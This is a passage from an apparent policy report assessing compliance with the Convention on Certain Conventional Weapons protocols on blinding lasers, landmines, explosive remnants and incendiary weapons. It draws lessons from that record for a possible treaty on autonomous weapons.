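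Lasers that dazzle temporarily are lawful too, but a laser that dazzles at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one. The ophthalmologist Myron Wolbarsht told Haystead that the energy needed to dazzle someone in daylight would almost inevitably cause permanent damage. Lawful and unlawful lasers may therefore differ more in their declared purpose than in what they can do.

The protocol also exempts permanent blindness that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate laser use. Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and Britain and the United States worried that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone would face war-crimes charges. Parties must take all feasible precautions against such injuries. The hardest case is a laser aimed at a soldier's binoculars, which blinds the soldier without damaging the glass. Doswald-Beck argues that this is deliberate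 blinding and therefore unlawful. Critics at the conference thought the exemption for lasers used against optical equipment would excuse it, and the wording partly supports them.

### Allegations since 1995

In December 2015 China's *PLA Daily* reported that the army was updating its "home-made blinding laser weapons". Laser Pointer Safety's *China: Military is equipped with blinding laser weapons* describes China's use of them as an apparent violation of Protocol IV. The protocol bans the use in war and the export of lasers designed to blind permanently, but not their possession. Futurism's *Chinese Military's Blinding Laser Weapons Violate International Agreement* cites an analyst, Rick Fisher, who thought that China might be trying to sell such guns abroad. But Popular Science's *Chinese Soldiers Have Laser Guns* gives their ostensible purpose as disabling the optics of drones and armoured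 vehicles, which the protocol allows. Inspectors with access to the design documents might have established what the lasers were designed to do, but there were no inspectors.

Other complaints concern lasers pointed at foreign crews in peacetime. In 2018 the United States protested that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two American airmen, and China denied it. In February 2023 the Philippine coast guard accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding the crew of one of its vessels (Radio Free Asia, *Philippine Coast Guard says Chinese vessel blinded crew with laser*, 2023). The Philippines summoned the Chinese ambassador, and China replied that its crew had used a hand-held speed detector and a green light pointer. In July 2025 Germany summoned the Chinese ambassador over a laser aimed at one of its aircraft near the Red Sea, and China again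 rejected the account.

These governments responded to the incidents with public accusations and diplomatic protests. None appears to have used the CCW's consultation procedure, and no neutral body ruled on the facts. The CCW would have been poorly suited to these disputes because its rules on use apply in armed conflict, the parties were not at war with each other, and the reported injuries were temporary or minor. Austria had wanted Protocol IV to apply in peacetime too, but the delegates agreed to cover only international and civil wars.

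No breach of Protocol IV seems to have been proved by late 2026. That is a good record, though some breaches would be hard to prove. A retinal burn shows that a laser struck the eye, but a rangefinder can leave the same burn as a weapon. During the 1991 Gulf War, an American soldier saw a red flash from an Iraqi bunker and lost the sight of one eye. Doctors identified a laser burn but could not tell from it what the Iraqi operator had intended.

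### The dispute over precedent

On 9 November 2015 Human Rights Watch (2015) released *Precedent for Preemption*, a report that presented Protocol IV as a model for banning fully autonomous weapons in advance. Two weeks later the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015) replied in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*. She combined her own historical analysis with one by Sean Watts into twelve conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed, and found that only one, pressure from civil society, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons.

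Human Rights Watch and Crootof disagree most about military value. Human Rights Watch accepts that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare and that autonomous weapons might, but concludes that this makes a ban more urgent. That may be right, but it does not answer Crootof's objection that states are less willing to give up more useful weapons. Human Rights Watch had itself gathered much of the evidence that blinding lasers were not very useful. People in the American programmes told it in 1995 that other "smart" weapons could do most of what the lasers did, and a laser gunner could not easily tell whether he had hit anything. Crootof points out that autonomous weapons can react faster than people and operate where people would die. Some American officers did value lasers, and the Army planned to buy 2,500, so the lasers had some military value. But the gap in usefulness between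 the two kinds of weapon is still large, and it is the strongest reason to doubt that the laser ban is a precedent for autonomous weapons.

Blinding lasers also cause one particular injury, which the negotiators could name in the definition, whereas an autonomous weapon may kill with an ordinary explosive charge. Human Rights Watch replies that both weapons offend against humanity and public conscience, and the European Parliament condemned deliberate blinding in those terms in 1995. Public conscience may help to produce a ban, but a doctor or investigator cannot use it to detect a breach. A retinal burn is ambiguous evidence, but it is still better than anything an autonomous weapon is likely to leave on a body.

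Armies that gave up blinding lasers could still shoot enemy soldiers, or dazzle them, as American forces did in Iraq. Crootof calls it "morally bizarre" that a laser may lawfully kill but not blind, though this distinction made the ban easier to accept. Whether an autonomous weapon has a substitute depends on the task. A remotely piloted drone can often replace one that chooses its own target, unless the enemy jams the radio link. No human operator can replace an automatic defence against a salvo of missiles that will arrive within seconds. Crootof's description of autonomous weapons as "uniquely effective" therefore fits some of them but not the whole class.

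In 2015 the two sides disagreed about whether autonomous weapons existed. Human Rights Watch, which defined fully autonomous weapons by the absence of meaningful human control, said they did not. Crootof said that weapons able to select and engage targets independently were already in use. By the definition in this report she was right, because Harpy was in service, and armies have since deployed others. Laser weapons had also come close to use before Protocol IV. The US Army had ordered prototypes and had sent two Stingrays to the Gulf War, but did not fire them. States can evidently give up a weapon very late in its development, but Protocol IV offers no example of an army withdrawing one it had come to depend on.

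Human Rights Watch's argument about proliferation is stronger. Experts at the ICRC's meetings predicted that rich countries would keep their monopoly on blinding lasers for twenty or thirty years at most, and the ZM-87 showed that even this estimate was too long. An army that expects its enemies to acquire a cheap weapon has a reason to prefer that nobody has it. The same reasoning could apply to small autonomous drones, although cheap weapons are also easier to build in secret.

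The group is also right that Protocol IV did not stop armies from using lasers for other purposes. But the negotiators protected those uses by limiting the ban to lasers designed to blind and exempting accidental injuries. Similar wording in a protocol on autonomous weapons could open the approval-button loophole.

The ICRC (2026) still cites earlier bans and restrictions in its case for limits on autonomous weapons. Protocols I and IV show that the CCW's parties can agree to ban all use of a weapon, and that such a ban can last for decades without inspectors. But before it accepted each ban, the United States had concluded that it did not need the weapon, so the good record of these two protocols is only weak evidence that the bans restrained armies.

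The cancelled rifle laser is the best evidence that the campaign and the negotiation mattered somewhat. It suggests that such efforts can be the deciding factor against a weapon of modest value that an army has not yet fielded. This is a reason to expect more from a narrow ban on a type of autonomous weapon that no army yet relies on than from a general ban on systems already in service.

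## Weapons already in use: landmines and explosive remnants

Almost every army owned landmines when the CCW's first parties wrote rules for them. Mines are cheap, need no operator and slow an attacker, so Protocol II of 1980 regulated them rather than banning them. It limited where armies could lay mines and set out what they had to record.

Under these rules an army could not lay mines by hand in a town or village unless ground combat was under way or imminent, the mines lay on or close to an enemy military objective, or the army protected civilians with fences, sentries or warnings. If it scattered mines from aircraft or artillery, it had to record their location accurately or fit each one with a device to make it harmless. It had to map minefields it had planned in advance, but only had to "endeavour" to map the rest. Once the fighting ended, the two sides had to exchange their records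 and try to agree on help with clearance.

The rules placed almost no limits on hand-laid mines themselves. An army could bury a nearly metal-free plastic mine in open country, leave it unfenced, and never remove it.

According to the Senate committee's report, combatants in the developing world had used millions of anti-personnel mines indiscriminately in the two decades to March 1995. The committee named three problems with the convention: only 42 states had joined, it had no means of verification, and it did not cover internal wars, where most of the civilian casualties had occurred.

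Scope and membership explain most of this failure. The wars in Cambodia and Angola were civil wars, which the 1980 rules did not cover. Neither Iran nor Iraq was a party during their eight-year war, and neither Iraq nor the United States was a party when both used mines in the 1991 Gulf War. It is hard to find a war before 1995 between two states bound by the rules. The wars in the former Yugoslavia come closest, and armies there did map many of their minefields. Bosnia's mine-clearance authority later held about 18,000 minefield records, though these covered only part of the mined land. The mapping was probably due more to Yugoslav military training than to the protocol.

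The next most important problem was the weakness of the rules. Even if the protocol had covered Cambodia and every faction had obeyed it, a mine laid lawfully to stop a patrol could still have killed a farmer ten years later. The lack of verification mattered least while the rules applied to so few wars, but it would have become important once the parties had fixed the other problems, as they partly did in 1996.

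### The rules of 1996

Amended Protocol II covers civil wars and regulates mines themselves as well as where armies lay them. Its requirements, which the ICRC reprints in full, differ by type of mine.

| Requirement | Hand-laid anti-personnel mines | Scattered anti-personnel mines | Anti-vehicle mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Always | Always | No |
| Self-destructing, with a back-up | Unless inside a fenced, marked and monitored area | Always | Scattered ones only, and only "to the extent feasible" |
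| Fenced and marked | Unless they self-destruct | Marked on the ground when feasible | Only as a feasible precaution |
| Recorded | Always | Always, by estimated area | Always |

A mine is detectable if a common mine detector responds to it as strongly as to a single eight-gram piece of iron. Mines made after 1 January 1997 must have the metal built in, but an army can attach it to older ones.

Under the self-destruction standard, no more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. Of 10,000 activated mines, up to 1,000 may remain dangerous after a month, but only ten after four months. If 1,000 do remain, the back-up mechanism, usually a battery that runs flat, can fail in only about one in a hundred of them. The standard excludes mines that never armed themselves, though deminers still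 have to treat them as live.

The fencing rule does not apply when an army loses control of the ground to an enemy attack, as often happens with minefields. Mines that spray fragments in one direction, like the American Claymore, can go without fences for 72 hours if the unit that placed them stays close by and keeps civilians out.

A state could also defer some of the technical rules. On joining, it could declare that it needed up to nine years from the protocol's entry into force in December 1998 to make its old anti-personnel mines detectable or self-destructing. During that period, it only had to minimize its use of non-compliant mines "to the extent feasible" and meet some interim standards for self-destruction. Even then, it could not export mines whose use the protocol prohibited. Parties also may not transfer any mines to armed groups, or anti-personnel mines to a state outside the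 protocol unless that state agrees to apply it.

### What changed in the stockpiles

Several large military powers outside the Ottawa Convention changed their mines to meet these rules. India's M14 is a small plastic mine that detectors could easily miss. India reported that it had stopped making undetectable mines at the start of 1997 and had added metal to its M14s, including those already in stock. Pakistan also reported switching to detectable models. In 2004 Russia's defence minister said the country had 26.5 million anti-personnel mines in its stockpile and that he expected the army to destroy most of them by 2015. Russia joined the protocol the next year, though age was also a reason to destroy many of these mines.

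In a list of national positions from the United Nations (2025), China states that it stopped importing non-compliant mines in 1996. "Import" may be a slip for "export", because China was then a major exporter and announced an export moratorium that year. Either way, China acted two years before it joined the protocol. Trade between states in anti-personnel mines shrank greatly in the 1990s, but the protocol was only partly responsible, because national moratoria and the campaign for a total ban also discouraged the trade.

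Most evidence of these changes comes from the governments that made them. The United Nations' *CCW Amended Protocol II Database* holds more than a thousand national reports submitted since 2006, including 17 that China had sent by 2024. Nobody inspects the stockpiles that the reports describe. A false claim about detectability would still be risky for a government, because anyone who dug up a recent Indian mine, for example, could test whether it was detectable.

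The changes are also plausible because they cost little. Eight grams of iron adds almost nothing to the price of a mine and helps an army find its own mines when it has to clear them. Self-destruction costs more, but the protocol lets armies fence hand-laid mines instead. Factories can make such changes over years of peacetime, whereas fencing a minefield depends on soldiers who may be under fire. For the same reason, a protocol on autonomous weapons might work better with limits built into the weapon, such as a timer that ends its search, than with duties on commanders in battle.

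### India and Pakistan, 2001–02

After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, India and Pakistan massed troops along their border and laid mines on a scale few armies had attempted in decades. Landmine Monitor, the research arm of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, estimated that the Indian army alone laid about two million. Both states had joined Amended Protocol II in 1999. The protocol allowed them to lay mines without self-destruction mechanisms if they fenced, marked and monitored the fields, recorded them and cleared them afterwards.

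Both governments said they had done so. Their armies mapped and fenced minefields, and lifted most of the mines after the crisis. But reports from border villages described inadequate fences and injured farmers and livestock. The mines also killed or injured many Indian soldiers, some while laying or clearing the fields. The campaign protested, but neither government appears to have used the protocol's consultation procedure against the other.

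This is probably the best large-scale evidence of compliance with the procedural rules, but conditions were unusually favourable. The Indian and Pakistani armies were disciplined and laid most of the mines on their own side of the border, where the farmers at risk were their own citizens and would want the land back. The expected war never came, so neither army had to maintain a fence during an invasion or hand a minefield to the enemy. Both might have behaved much the same way without the protocol.

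### Russia and Ukraine since 2022

The war in Ukraine is a harder test of Amended Protocol II because both sides had accepted it, Ukraine in 1999 and Russia in 2005. Neither can excuse a breach by arguing that the protocol does not cover the war or that it is not a party. Russia's nine-year deferral ended by 2014, even if it ran from the date Russia joined.

Landmine Monitor (2025) attributes widespread use of anti-personnel mines to Russia and Myanmar. Russia never joined the Ottawa Convention, so its use of these mines is not unlawful in itself. Whether Russia has breached the CCW depends on which mines its forces use and how. Myanmar has joined neither treaty.

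The clearest allegations concern scattered mines. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that Russian drones have dropped anti-personnel mines around the city of Kherson. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both inherited the PFM-1, or "petal mine", a plastic mine small enough to fit in a hand, from the Soviet Union. The original version has no self-destruction mechanism, so an army that scatters it breaks the protocol wherever it lands. The later PFM-1S destroys itself, and deminers can identify it by a letter on the casing. Using the PFM-1S might be lawful against a military target, but not on a residential street where there is no such target.

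Human Rights Watch investigators who visited the Ukrainian city of Izium in 2022 concluded that Ukrainian rockets had spread petal mines there while Russian troops held the city. Because a mine's type does not show who scattered it, they relied on where the mines fell and who controlled the ground. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) also reports signs of more recent Ukrainian use, though the scale is unclear. Ukraine is a party to both the CCW and the Ottawa Convention, which bans such mines outright.

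Compliance is harder to judge for hand-laid minefields. Russian troops laid deep belts of mines across southern Ukraine, and deminers on recaptured land often find no fence. The Russians may never have built one, or the battle may have destroyed it. The protocol excuses an army from maintaining fences once enemy action has driven it out, so the state of a field after recapture is poor evidence of whether the army that laid it complied.

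Ukraine cannot count on getting minefield maps. The protocol requires both sides to share minefield records after active hostilities end, but either side may withhold them for security reasons while one side's troops remain on the other's territory. During an occupation, records could be withheld for decades.

Russia has used the POM-3, a mine that a seismic sensor sets off when somebody walks nearby. The sensor makes it slightly more like an autonomous weapon than the mines the negotiators had in mind. The convention's protocol on mines regulates the POM-3's self-destruction timer but has no rule on what a sensor must be able to recognise.

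Ukraine and the European Union have condemned Russia's mine use at CCW meetings. Russia says it complies, and the annual conference has not ruled on the question.

### American policy and the mines near Shiraz

The United States last used anti-personnel mines on a large scale in 1991, in Iraq and Kuwait, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute. The country has since used only one, in Afghanistan in 2002. The institute also counts seven American landmine policies since 1996.

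US landmine policy has changed with the presidency. President Trump's first administration relaxed the limits in 2020, and President Biden restored a near-global ban in 2022, with an exception for the Korean peninsula. On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth withdrew Biden's restrictions. The interim policy from the Department of War (2025) contains no geographic limits and lets the commanders of US forces in each region approve the use of mines in major contingencies or "other exceptional circumstances".

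The same document cites Amended Protocol II as a binding obligation. It commits to using detectable mines, recording minefields, giving civilians feasible warnings and dealing promptly with the mines once hostilities end. It also goes further than the protocol by requiring every mine, including hand-laid ones, to be designed to destroy itself within 30 days. According to the Department of Defense, the 2020 policy also cited the protocol. The treaty rules have therefore remained in place through reversals that removed the limits one president had set on his own.

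That is some evidence that treaty rules last longer than national policy. But all American scatterable mines already had self-destruction devices in 1995, before the parties adopted the amended protocol, so keeping this promise was easy. In 2020 a Pentagon official gave a failure rate of six in a million for the air-dropped Gator mines, according to Task & Purpose's *The US military can officially sow the Earth with land mines again*, while the protocol allows a thousand in a million. After the 1991 war, however, a contractor clearing part of Kuwait found well over a thousand American scatterable mines that had not destroyed themselves. Mines that never armed may account for much of the difference, so a good test result may be of little use to a deminer.

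In March 2026, during the war with Iran, photographs appeared of small metal canisters in a residential area outside the city of Shiraz. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that four munitions experts identified them as American BLU-91/B anti-tank mines from the Gator system, which no party to the war other than the United States was known to possess. Iranian state television said that several people had died. CBS News reported in *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines* that it could not confirm the pictures itself.

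Gator can scatter anti-personnel mines together with anti-tank mines. An analyst quoted by Common Dreams saw only anti-tank mines in the photographs, but said that anti-personnel mines might not have been found. The US military released a photograph from the same war that shows an F-16 with containers that could hold such mines, though the Open Source Munitions Portal (2026) says only that the containers "may be associated" with the mines in Iran.

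Even if the identification is right, the pictures do not prove a breach. The protocol allows scattered anti-tank mines near a village if they are aimed at a military objective, the expected harm to civilians is not excessive, and the attacker takes feasible precautions. It requires effective warning "unless circumstances do not permit". The War Zone suggested that the target might have been mobile missile launchers, and an air force trying to trap them would argue that a warning would have let them escape. Whether that argument holds depends on the road, the target and the orders, and the Pentagon has the best evidence on all three.

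Iran is not a party to the CCW, so under Article 7 of the convention the United States had no obligations to Iran under the protocol unless Iran had formally agreed to apply the rules. General humanitarian law and the Pentagon's own policy still applied. In April, Human Rights Watch's *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026) put thirteen questions to Hegseth, including which mines US forces had used, where, and with what warning. No party appears to have asked for consultations under the protocol.

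### Explosive remnants of war

Under Protocol V, the state in control of the land must clear unexploded and abandoned munitions after the fighting, and if the army that used them has left, it must help "where feasible". Each army must record what it used and where "to the maximum extent possible and as far as practicable". It must share this information without delay after active hostilities end, subject to its "legitimate security interests". The annex on what to record is voluntary.

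With so many qualifications, an army could keep poor records and hand over nothing for years without clearly breaking the protocol. Governments seldom publish what they hand over, so few cases are documented. In 2009, nearly three years after the war in Lebanon, Israel gave the United Nations maps of its 2006 cluster-bomb strikes there. Protocol V was not yet in force during the fighting and Israel had not joined it, so the case shows that a state may share such data even when the protocol does not require it. Because of the delay, clearance teams had spent those years searching without the maps.

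### What reports from wars can prove

An unexploded mine is unusually good evidence because deminers can establish its model, often its country of origin, and whether it contains enough metal to be detected or has a self-destruction device. These details, together with the date and path of delivery, can sometimes prove a breach of the technical rules. Procedural breaches are much harder to prove, because the evidence is a map in an army's files or a fence that has since disappeared.

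Casualty totals are a poor measure of compliance. Mines and explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). But armies or armed groups had laid some of those mines lawfully, decades earlier, or in countries outside the CCW. Provisional casualty figures from Landmine Monitor (2026), which also cover cluster-munition remnants and other leftover explosives, are 1,602 for Syria, 745 for Myanmar and only 275 for Ukraine. Ukraine's lower figure does not mean that its land is safer. ReliefWeb's *Landmines* (2026) puts the area at risk of contamination at about 132,000 square kilometres, more than a fifth of the country. Civilians have fled much of the front line, and researchers have little access to occupied territory.

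The people who gather these reports also want a total ban on anti-personnel mines. Landmine Monitor belongs to the campaign for one, which Human Rights Watch helped to found. This does not make their findings false, and both have reported apparent use by Ukraine despite wide sympathy for its cause. But they record any use of anti-personnel mines as a problem, whether or not the CCW permits it, so a count of their reports would overstate breaches of Amended Protocol II.

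Investigators seldom examine a minefield that an army fences, maps and clears without an accident, so the protocol looks worse than it is. But they also miss breaches in areas they cannot enter, and the army that laid the mines often controls access.

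## Incendiary weapons: a narrow definition and a reservation

Protocol III of 1980 restricts incendiary weapons, which set fires or burn people. It grew largely out of public anger at the American use of napalm in Vietnam. By August 2026, 117 states had accepted it. According to Human Rights Watch's *Uncontrolled Burn* (2026), some negotiating governments wanted a total ban but settled for restrictions because Cold War pressures made a ban impossible. Armies already had these weapons and meant to keep them, so Protocol III has more in common with the landmine rules than with the ban on blinding lasers.

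The protocol, which the ICRC reprints, forbids any attack on civilians or civilian property with incendiary weapons. It also forbids, without exception, using them from aircraft against a military target inside a "concentration of civilians", such as a town, a refugee camp or a column of evacuees. An army may fire them from the ground at such a target only if the target is "clearly separated" from the civilians and the army takes all feasible precautions to confine the fire. Armies may not attack forests with incendiary weapons unless the forests hide soldiers or other military targets, or are military targets themselves.

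An army may still burn enemy soldiers who are away from civilians. China objected to this when it signed the convention in 1981.

The stricter rule for aircraft would have outlawed the fire-bombing of Dresden and Tokyo in 1945. But an incendiary rocket launched from the ground burns people as badly as a bomb dropped from the air, and Britain and France declared that they did not regard air attack as inherently less accurate than other kinds of attack. France and Canada also declared that a physical barrier could count as separation, so a target might count as separated from civilians who live on the other side of a thick wall.

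In recent years, no air force has firebombed a city on the scale of the 1945 attacks on Tokyo. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Incendiary Weapons* (2025) attributes this to public outrage and changes in the law. Guided bombs are at least as good an explanation, because an air force that can hit a factory no longer needs to burn down the district around it.

### What counts as an incendiary weapon

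Protocol III covers a weapon only if it is "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people. Napalm bombs and flame-throwers clearly qualify. The definition excludes munitions with "incidental incendiary effects", such as smoke, tracer and illumination rounds. It also excludes munitions that combine fire with blast, fragments or armour penetration, if the fire is meant for targets such as vehicles and buildings, not people.

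White phosphorus is the main substance in dispute. It ignites on contact with oxygen, burns at about 815°C and gives off dense white smoke, which armies use to hide troops. Particles left in a wound can catch fire again when a nurse removes the dressing. The negotiators knew of the danger, as burn specialists had testified at an expert conference in 1974 that white phosphorus and napalm generally caused deeper and more dangerous burns than other fires. Some states objected to leaving white phosphorus out of the definition.

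An attack on the Lebanese town of Yohmor on 3 March 2026 illustrates how the definition works. Human Rights Watch verified eight images and concluded that Israeli artillery had burst at least two white phosphorus munitions over homes. These munitions scatter burning felt wedges over an area 125 to 250 metres across. Some of the images show workers putting out fires on roofs and in a car.

Protocol III probably does not cover smoke shells, which artillery rounds with white phosphorus generally are. The phosphorus burns whatever it lands on, but the protocol defines incendiary weapons by what they were designed for. In 2023 the Israeli army defended its white phosphorus shells on this ground, saying they were for smokescreens and the law did not class them as incendiary weapons.

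Even if the definition covered the shells, the looser rule would apply, because they were fired from guns on the ground, although they burst in the air. Israel would have to show that there was a military target in Yohmor clearly separated from the residents, and that the gunners had taken precautions. Fires on the roofs of houses would make that hard to argue. But Israel has never accepted Protocol III, so it could not have breached it in any case. Human Rights Watch calls the attack unlawful under the general rule against indiscriminate attacks, which binds every state.

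The definition can exclude a shell even when soldiers use it for its incendiary effect. American artillerymen wrote in an army magazine in 2005 that they had fired "shake and bake" missions in Fallujah the year before, driving insurgents out of cover with white phosphorus and then killing them with high explosive. The United States had not yet accepted Protocol III, but if it had, it could have argued that the white phosphorus shells were designed to produce smoke. Ibbotson and Shang (2025), in *Is White phosphorus an inhumane weapon?*, consider white phosphorus inhumane but conclude that its use for smoke and illumination is legal. They add that even if the protocol covered it, armies could still legally use it against combatants.

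Panama has proposed defining incendiary weapons by their effects on people, whatever their purpose. This would close the gap, but ordinary explosives also start fires, so negotiators would need a threshold. It would also restrict the white phosphorus smoke shells that armies use to protect their own troops. Manufacturers, including one in Israel, have made smoke shells without white phosphorus, which weakens that objection. A definition based on design is easier to check in advance, but it leaves out munitions known to be hazardous if their manufacturers intended them for something else. A definition of autonomous weapons could have the same weakness.

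### The American reservation

The United States accepted Protocol III on 21 January 2009 with a reservation to both rules on military targets located among civilians. According to the text in the UN Treaty Collection, it reserved the right to use incendiary weapons against such targets where it judges that they "would cause fewer casualties and/or less collateral damage than alternative weapons", and promised to take all feasible precautions when doing so. It also declared that commanders should be judged only on the information reasonably available to them at the time.

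The reservation replaces a flat prohibition with the attacker's own judgment of whether incendiary weapons would do less harm than other weapons. That judgment may sometimes be right. A fire hot enough to destroy the germs in a biological weapons laboratory could kill fewer people than an explosion that scattered them over a city. American officials used this example to explain the reservation to other governments. According to Denmark, they said it was meant only for "highly specific circumstances" of this kind. But the text does not mention laboratories, and as written it covers any military target in any town.

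Sixteen European states objected to the reservation between 1 and 5 February 2010. They probably timed this deliberately, because treaty law generally treats a state as accepting a reservation if it does not object within twelve months of being notified. All sixteen said the reservation was, or appeared to be, contrary to the protocol's object and purpose. Austria said it affected essential obligations, and Germany said it left the application of the rules to a military commander's discretion. France argued that the reservation could not guarantee the protection of civilians, despite the American assurances. Finland pointed out that the United States had kept the duty to take precautions but dropped the requirement of clear separation.

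Denmark welcomed the narrower American explanation but still objected. Britain said it would not object if the reservation really was limited to biological weapons plants and similar targets.

The reservation's legal effect is unsettled. None of the objectors refused to have the protocol in force with the United States. If the reservation is valid, under the usual rule the disputed provisions do not apply between the United States and an objector to the extent of the reservation, which gives the United States nearly everything it asked for. If it is invalid, the United States may owe the objectors full compliance. Norway and Sweden took that view, declaring that the protocol applied without the United States "benefiting from its reservation". The United States has long rejected the idea that a treaty can bind a state to terms it refused, and the CCW has no court to settle the question.

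The objections may matter little in war, since nearly all the objectors are American allies or friendly neutrals, and Russia and China did not object. The United States does not appear to have publicly relied on the reservation in any attack since 2009, so its practical effect is unknown.

A protocol on autonomous weapons could attract a similar reservation. Governments that want these weapons already argue that the weapons may hit targets more precisely than people do. Such a government could join the protocol but reserve the right to use them whenever it judged that they would cause less harm. The drafters could prevent this by forbidding reservations, as the Ottawa Convention does. Protocol III has no such clause, and including one in a new protocol might keep some military powers from joining.

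### Why incendiary attacks continue

Reports of burned towns are evidence of how well states obey Protocol III only when it is clear whether the attacking state had accepted the protocol and what weapons it used.

| Attacks | Weapon | Had the user accepted Protocol III? | Does the definition cover the weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria, government forces, to 2024 | Ground-launched incendiary rockets | No | Yes |
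| South Sudan, air force, 2025 | Barrels of flammable material dropped from aircraft | No | Yes |
| Gaza and Lebanon, Israel, 2023–26 | White phosphorus artillery shells | No | Probably not |
| Iraq and Syria, US-led coalition, 2017 | White phosphorus munitions | The United States had, with its reservation | Probably not |
| Kherson in Ukraine, apparently Russia, 2024 | Improvised firebombs dropped by drones | Yes | Yes |

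The main legal obstacle to applying the protocol in Syria and South Sudan is that neither country has joined the CCW. Human Rights Watch's *Incendiary Weapons* (2023) reports that Syrian government forces fired incendiary rockets at four towns and villages, including Darat Azza and al-Atarib. In March 2025 South Sudan's air force killed at least 58 people in at least four attacks with barrels of flammable material. The protocol forbids dropping these on villages.

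Russia, which had accepted Protocol III, fought alongside the Syrian government. In June 2016 the Russian state broadcaster RT aired footage of incendiary cluster bombs on a Russian jet at its base in Syria. The footage does not show where the bombs fell, so it does not establish a breach on its own.

Israel's white phosphorus attacks fall outside the protocol both because Israel has not accepted it and because its definition of incendiary weapons does not cover them. In January 2009, Israeli white phosphorus shells hit a United Nations compound in Gaza City, injuring three people and starting fires that destroyed medical supplies worth $3.7 million. After a court case, the Israeli army said in 2013 that it would stop using such shells in populated areas, with narrow exceptions. It used them over Gaza again in October 2023. Ahmad Baydoun, a researcher at TU Delft in the Netherlands, has recorded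 286 bursts over southern Lebanon between that month and May 2026. Human Rights Watch has not independently verified the 2023 and 2024 bursts in his archive, but by June 2024 its own researchers had found white phosphorus use in at least 17 Lebanese municipalities.

Lebanon and Palestine have both accepted Protocol III, but Israel has not, so under Article 7 of the convention it has no obligations to them under the protocol. Even if Israel accepted it, it could probably keep firing the same white phosphorus shells. The United States is a clearer example, because it had accepted the protocol eight years before the coalition it led used white phosphorus against the Islamic State.

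The strongest evidence of a breach of Protocol III comes from the war in Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine both accepted the protocol in 1982, when they were Soviet republics. *Incendiary Weapons* (2023), from the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, noted that early in the full-scale war investigators often could not tell which side had launched an incendiary attack, because both had the same rockets. Small drones have made some attacks easier to attribute because their operators film them.

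In November 2024 a Telegram channel linked to the Russian military posted a video of a drone dropping two improvised incendiary weapons on vehicles at Kherson's regional cancer hospital. A photograph from the city's prosecutors showed that the vehicles were ambulances. Another video, from two days later, shows a drone dropping what appears to be a small firebomb through a hole in a shop's roof.

Firebombs of this kind meet the definition of an incendiary weapon, drones deliver them from the air, and a city hospital is surrounded by civilians. Even if the operators believed the ambulances were carrying soldiers, the rule on air attacks has no exception for military targets in such a place. The main remaining doubt is who flew the drone, and the channel that published the video points to a Russian unit. Inspectors could have added little to this evidence, and the CCW had no means of penalizing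 Russia for the attack.

Since September 2024 the Russian and Ukrainian armies have used "dragon drones", which pour burning material over a strip of ground, often along lines of trees. Protocol III permits this if the trees hide soldiers and no civilians live nearby. The protocol's rule on air attack was written in 1980, long before these drones existed, but it covers them as well as bombers because it does not depend on the type of aircraft.

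### Attempts to reopen the protocol

The parties did not discuss incendiary weapons at their meetings for thirty years after adopting Protocol III. They took up the subject in 2010, after Israel's attacks in Gaza, and gave the protocol its own agenda item in 2017 and 2018. Russia then blocked the item's renewal. In 2021 Ireland proposed informal consultations, and in 2024 ten states, including Austria, Mexico and the Philippines, made a similar proposal. Russia was the main opponent both times, and its objection was enough to block both proposals.

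At the 2024 meeting Ukraine submitted a paper accusing Russia of using incendiary weapons that the CCW restricts. Russia blocked any mention of incendiary weapons in the meeting's report.

Between 2021 and 2025, at least 27 parties asked for dedicated discussions, but only about ten wanted to amend or strengthen the protocol. Russia's consent would not guarantee a wider definition, since the United States, China, India and Israel are all missing from Human Rights Watch's list of states that asked for discussions. Pressure outside the CCW has had some effect. In 2025, after investors complained, the Japanese company Daikin said it would stop making white phosphorus shells.

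Ten states asked for incendiary weapons to be on the agenda of the Review Conference in November 2026. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the conference began in disarray because Russia blocked the agenda. There is no sign that the conference agreed to reopen Protocol III. In its *Statement delivered by Laura Boillot, CCW Meeting of State Parties* (2024), the campaign group Article 36 complained that some of the governments preventing a discussion of incendiary weapons also insist that autonomous weapons belong only in the CCW. A protocol on autonomous weapons would probably need revision much sooner than one on napalm, and the same governments could block that revision too.

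## What consensus has produced and blocked, 1980 to 2026

The CCW's parties last adopted a new protocol in November 2003. That agreement, Protocol V, covers what weapons leave behind, and the last new limits on using a weapon date from 1996. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a blog summary of a Guardian article, repeats the newspaper's statement that the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons for 30 years. The statement overlooks Protocol V but is correct about limits on use.

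| Subject | Talks | Result | Main objectors | Their grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments, mines, incendiaries | To 1980 | Three protocols | Military powers, to wider bans | Armies relied on the weapons |
| Blinding lasers | 1994–95 | Protocol IV | United States, until September 1995 | Risk to other military lasers |
| Landmines | 1994–96 | Amended Protocol II | Several military powers, to a total ban | Military value |
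| Explosive remnants | 2001–03 | Protocol V | None by the end | – |
| Anti-vehicle mines | 2001–06 | No protocol | Russia, China, Pakistan | Military value, cost |
| Cluster munitions | 2006–11 | No protocol | About 50 states | The draft was too weak |
| Autonomous weapons | Since 2014 | Drafting until 2028 | Russia, United States, Israel, to binding rules | Existing law is enough |

Objections sometimes prevented a protocol, but in 1980 and 1996 they only narrowed the result. The cluster-munition talks were unusual because the states that stopped them wanted stricter rules.

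### Mines, and a treaty made elsewhere

The landmine protocol of May 1996 disappointed governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines altogether. Canada invited them to a meeting in Ottawa that October. About fifty states that endorsed the aim of a ban took part in full, while others could only observe. At the end of the meeting, Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, surprised delegates by asking them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty that had not yet been negotiated.

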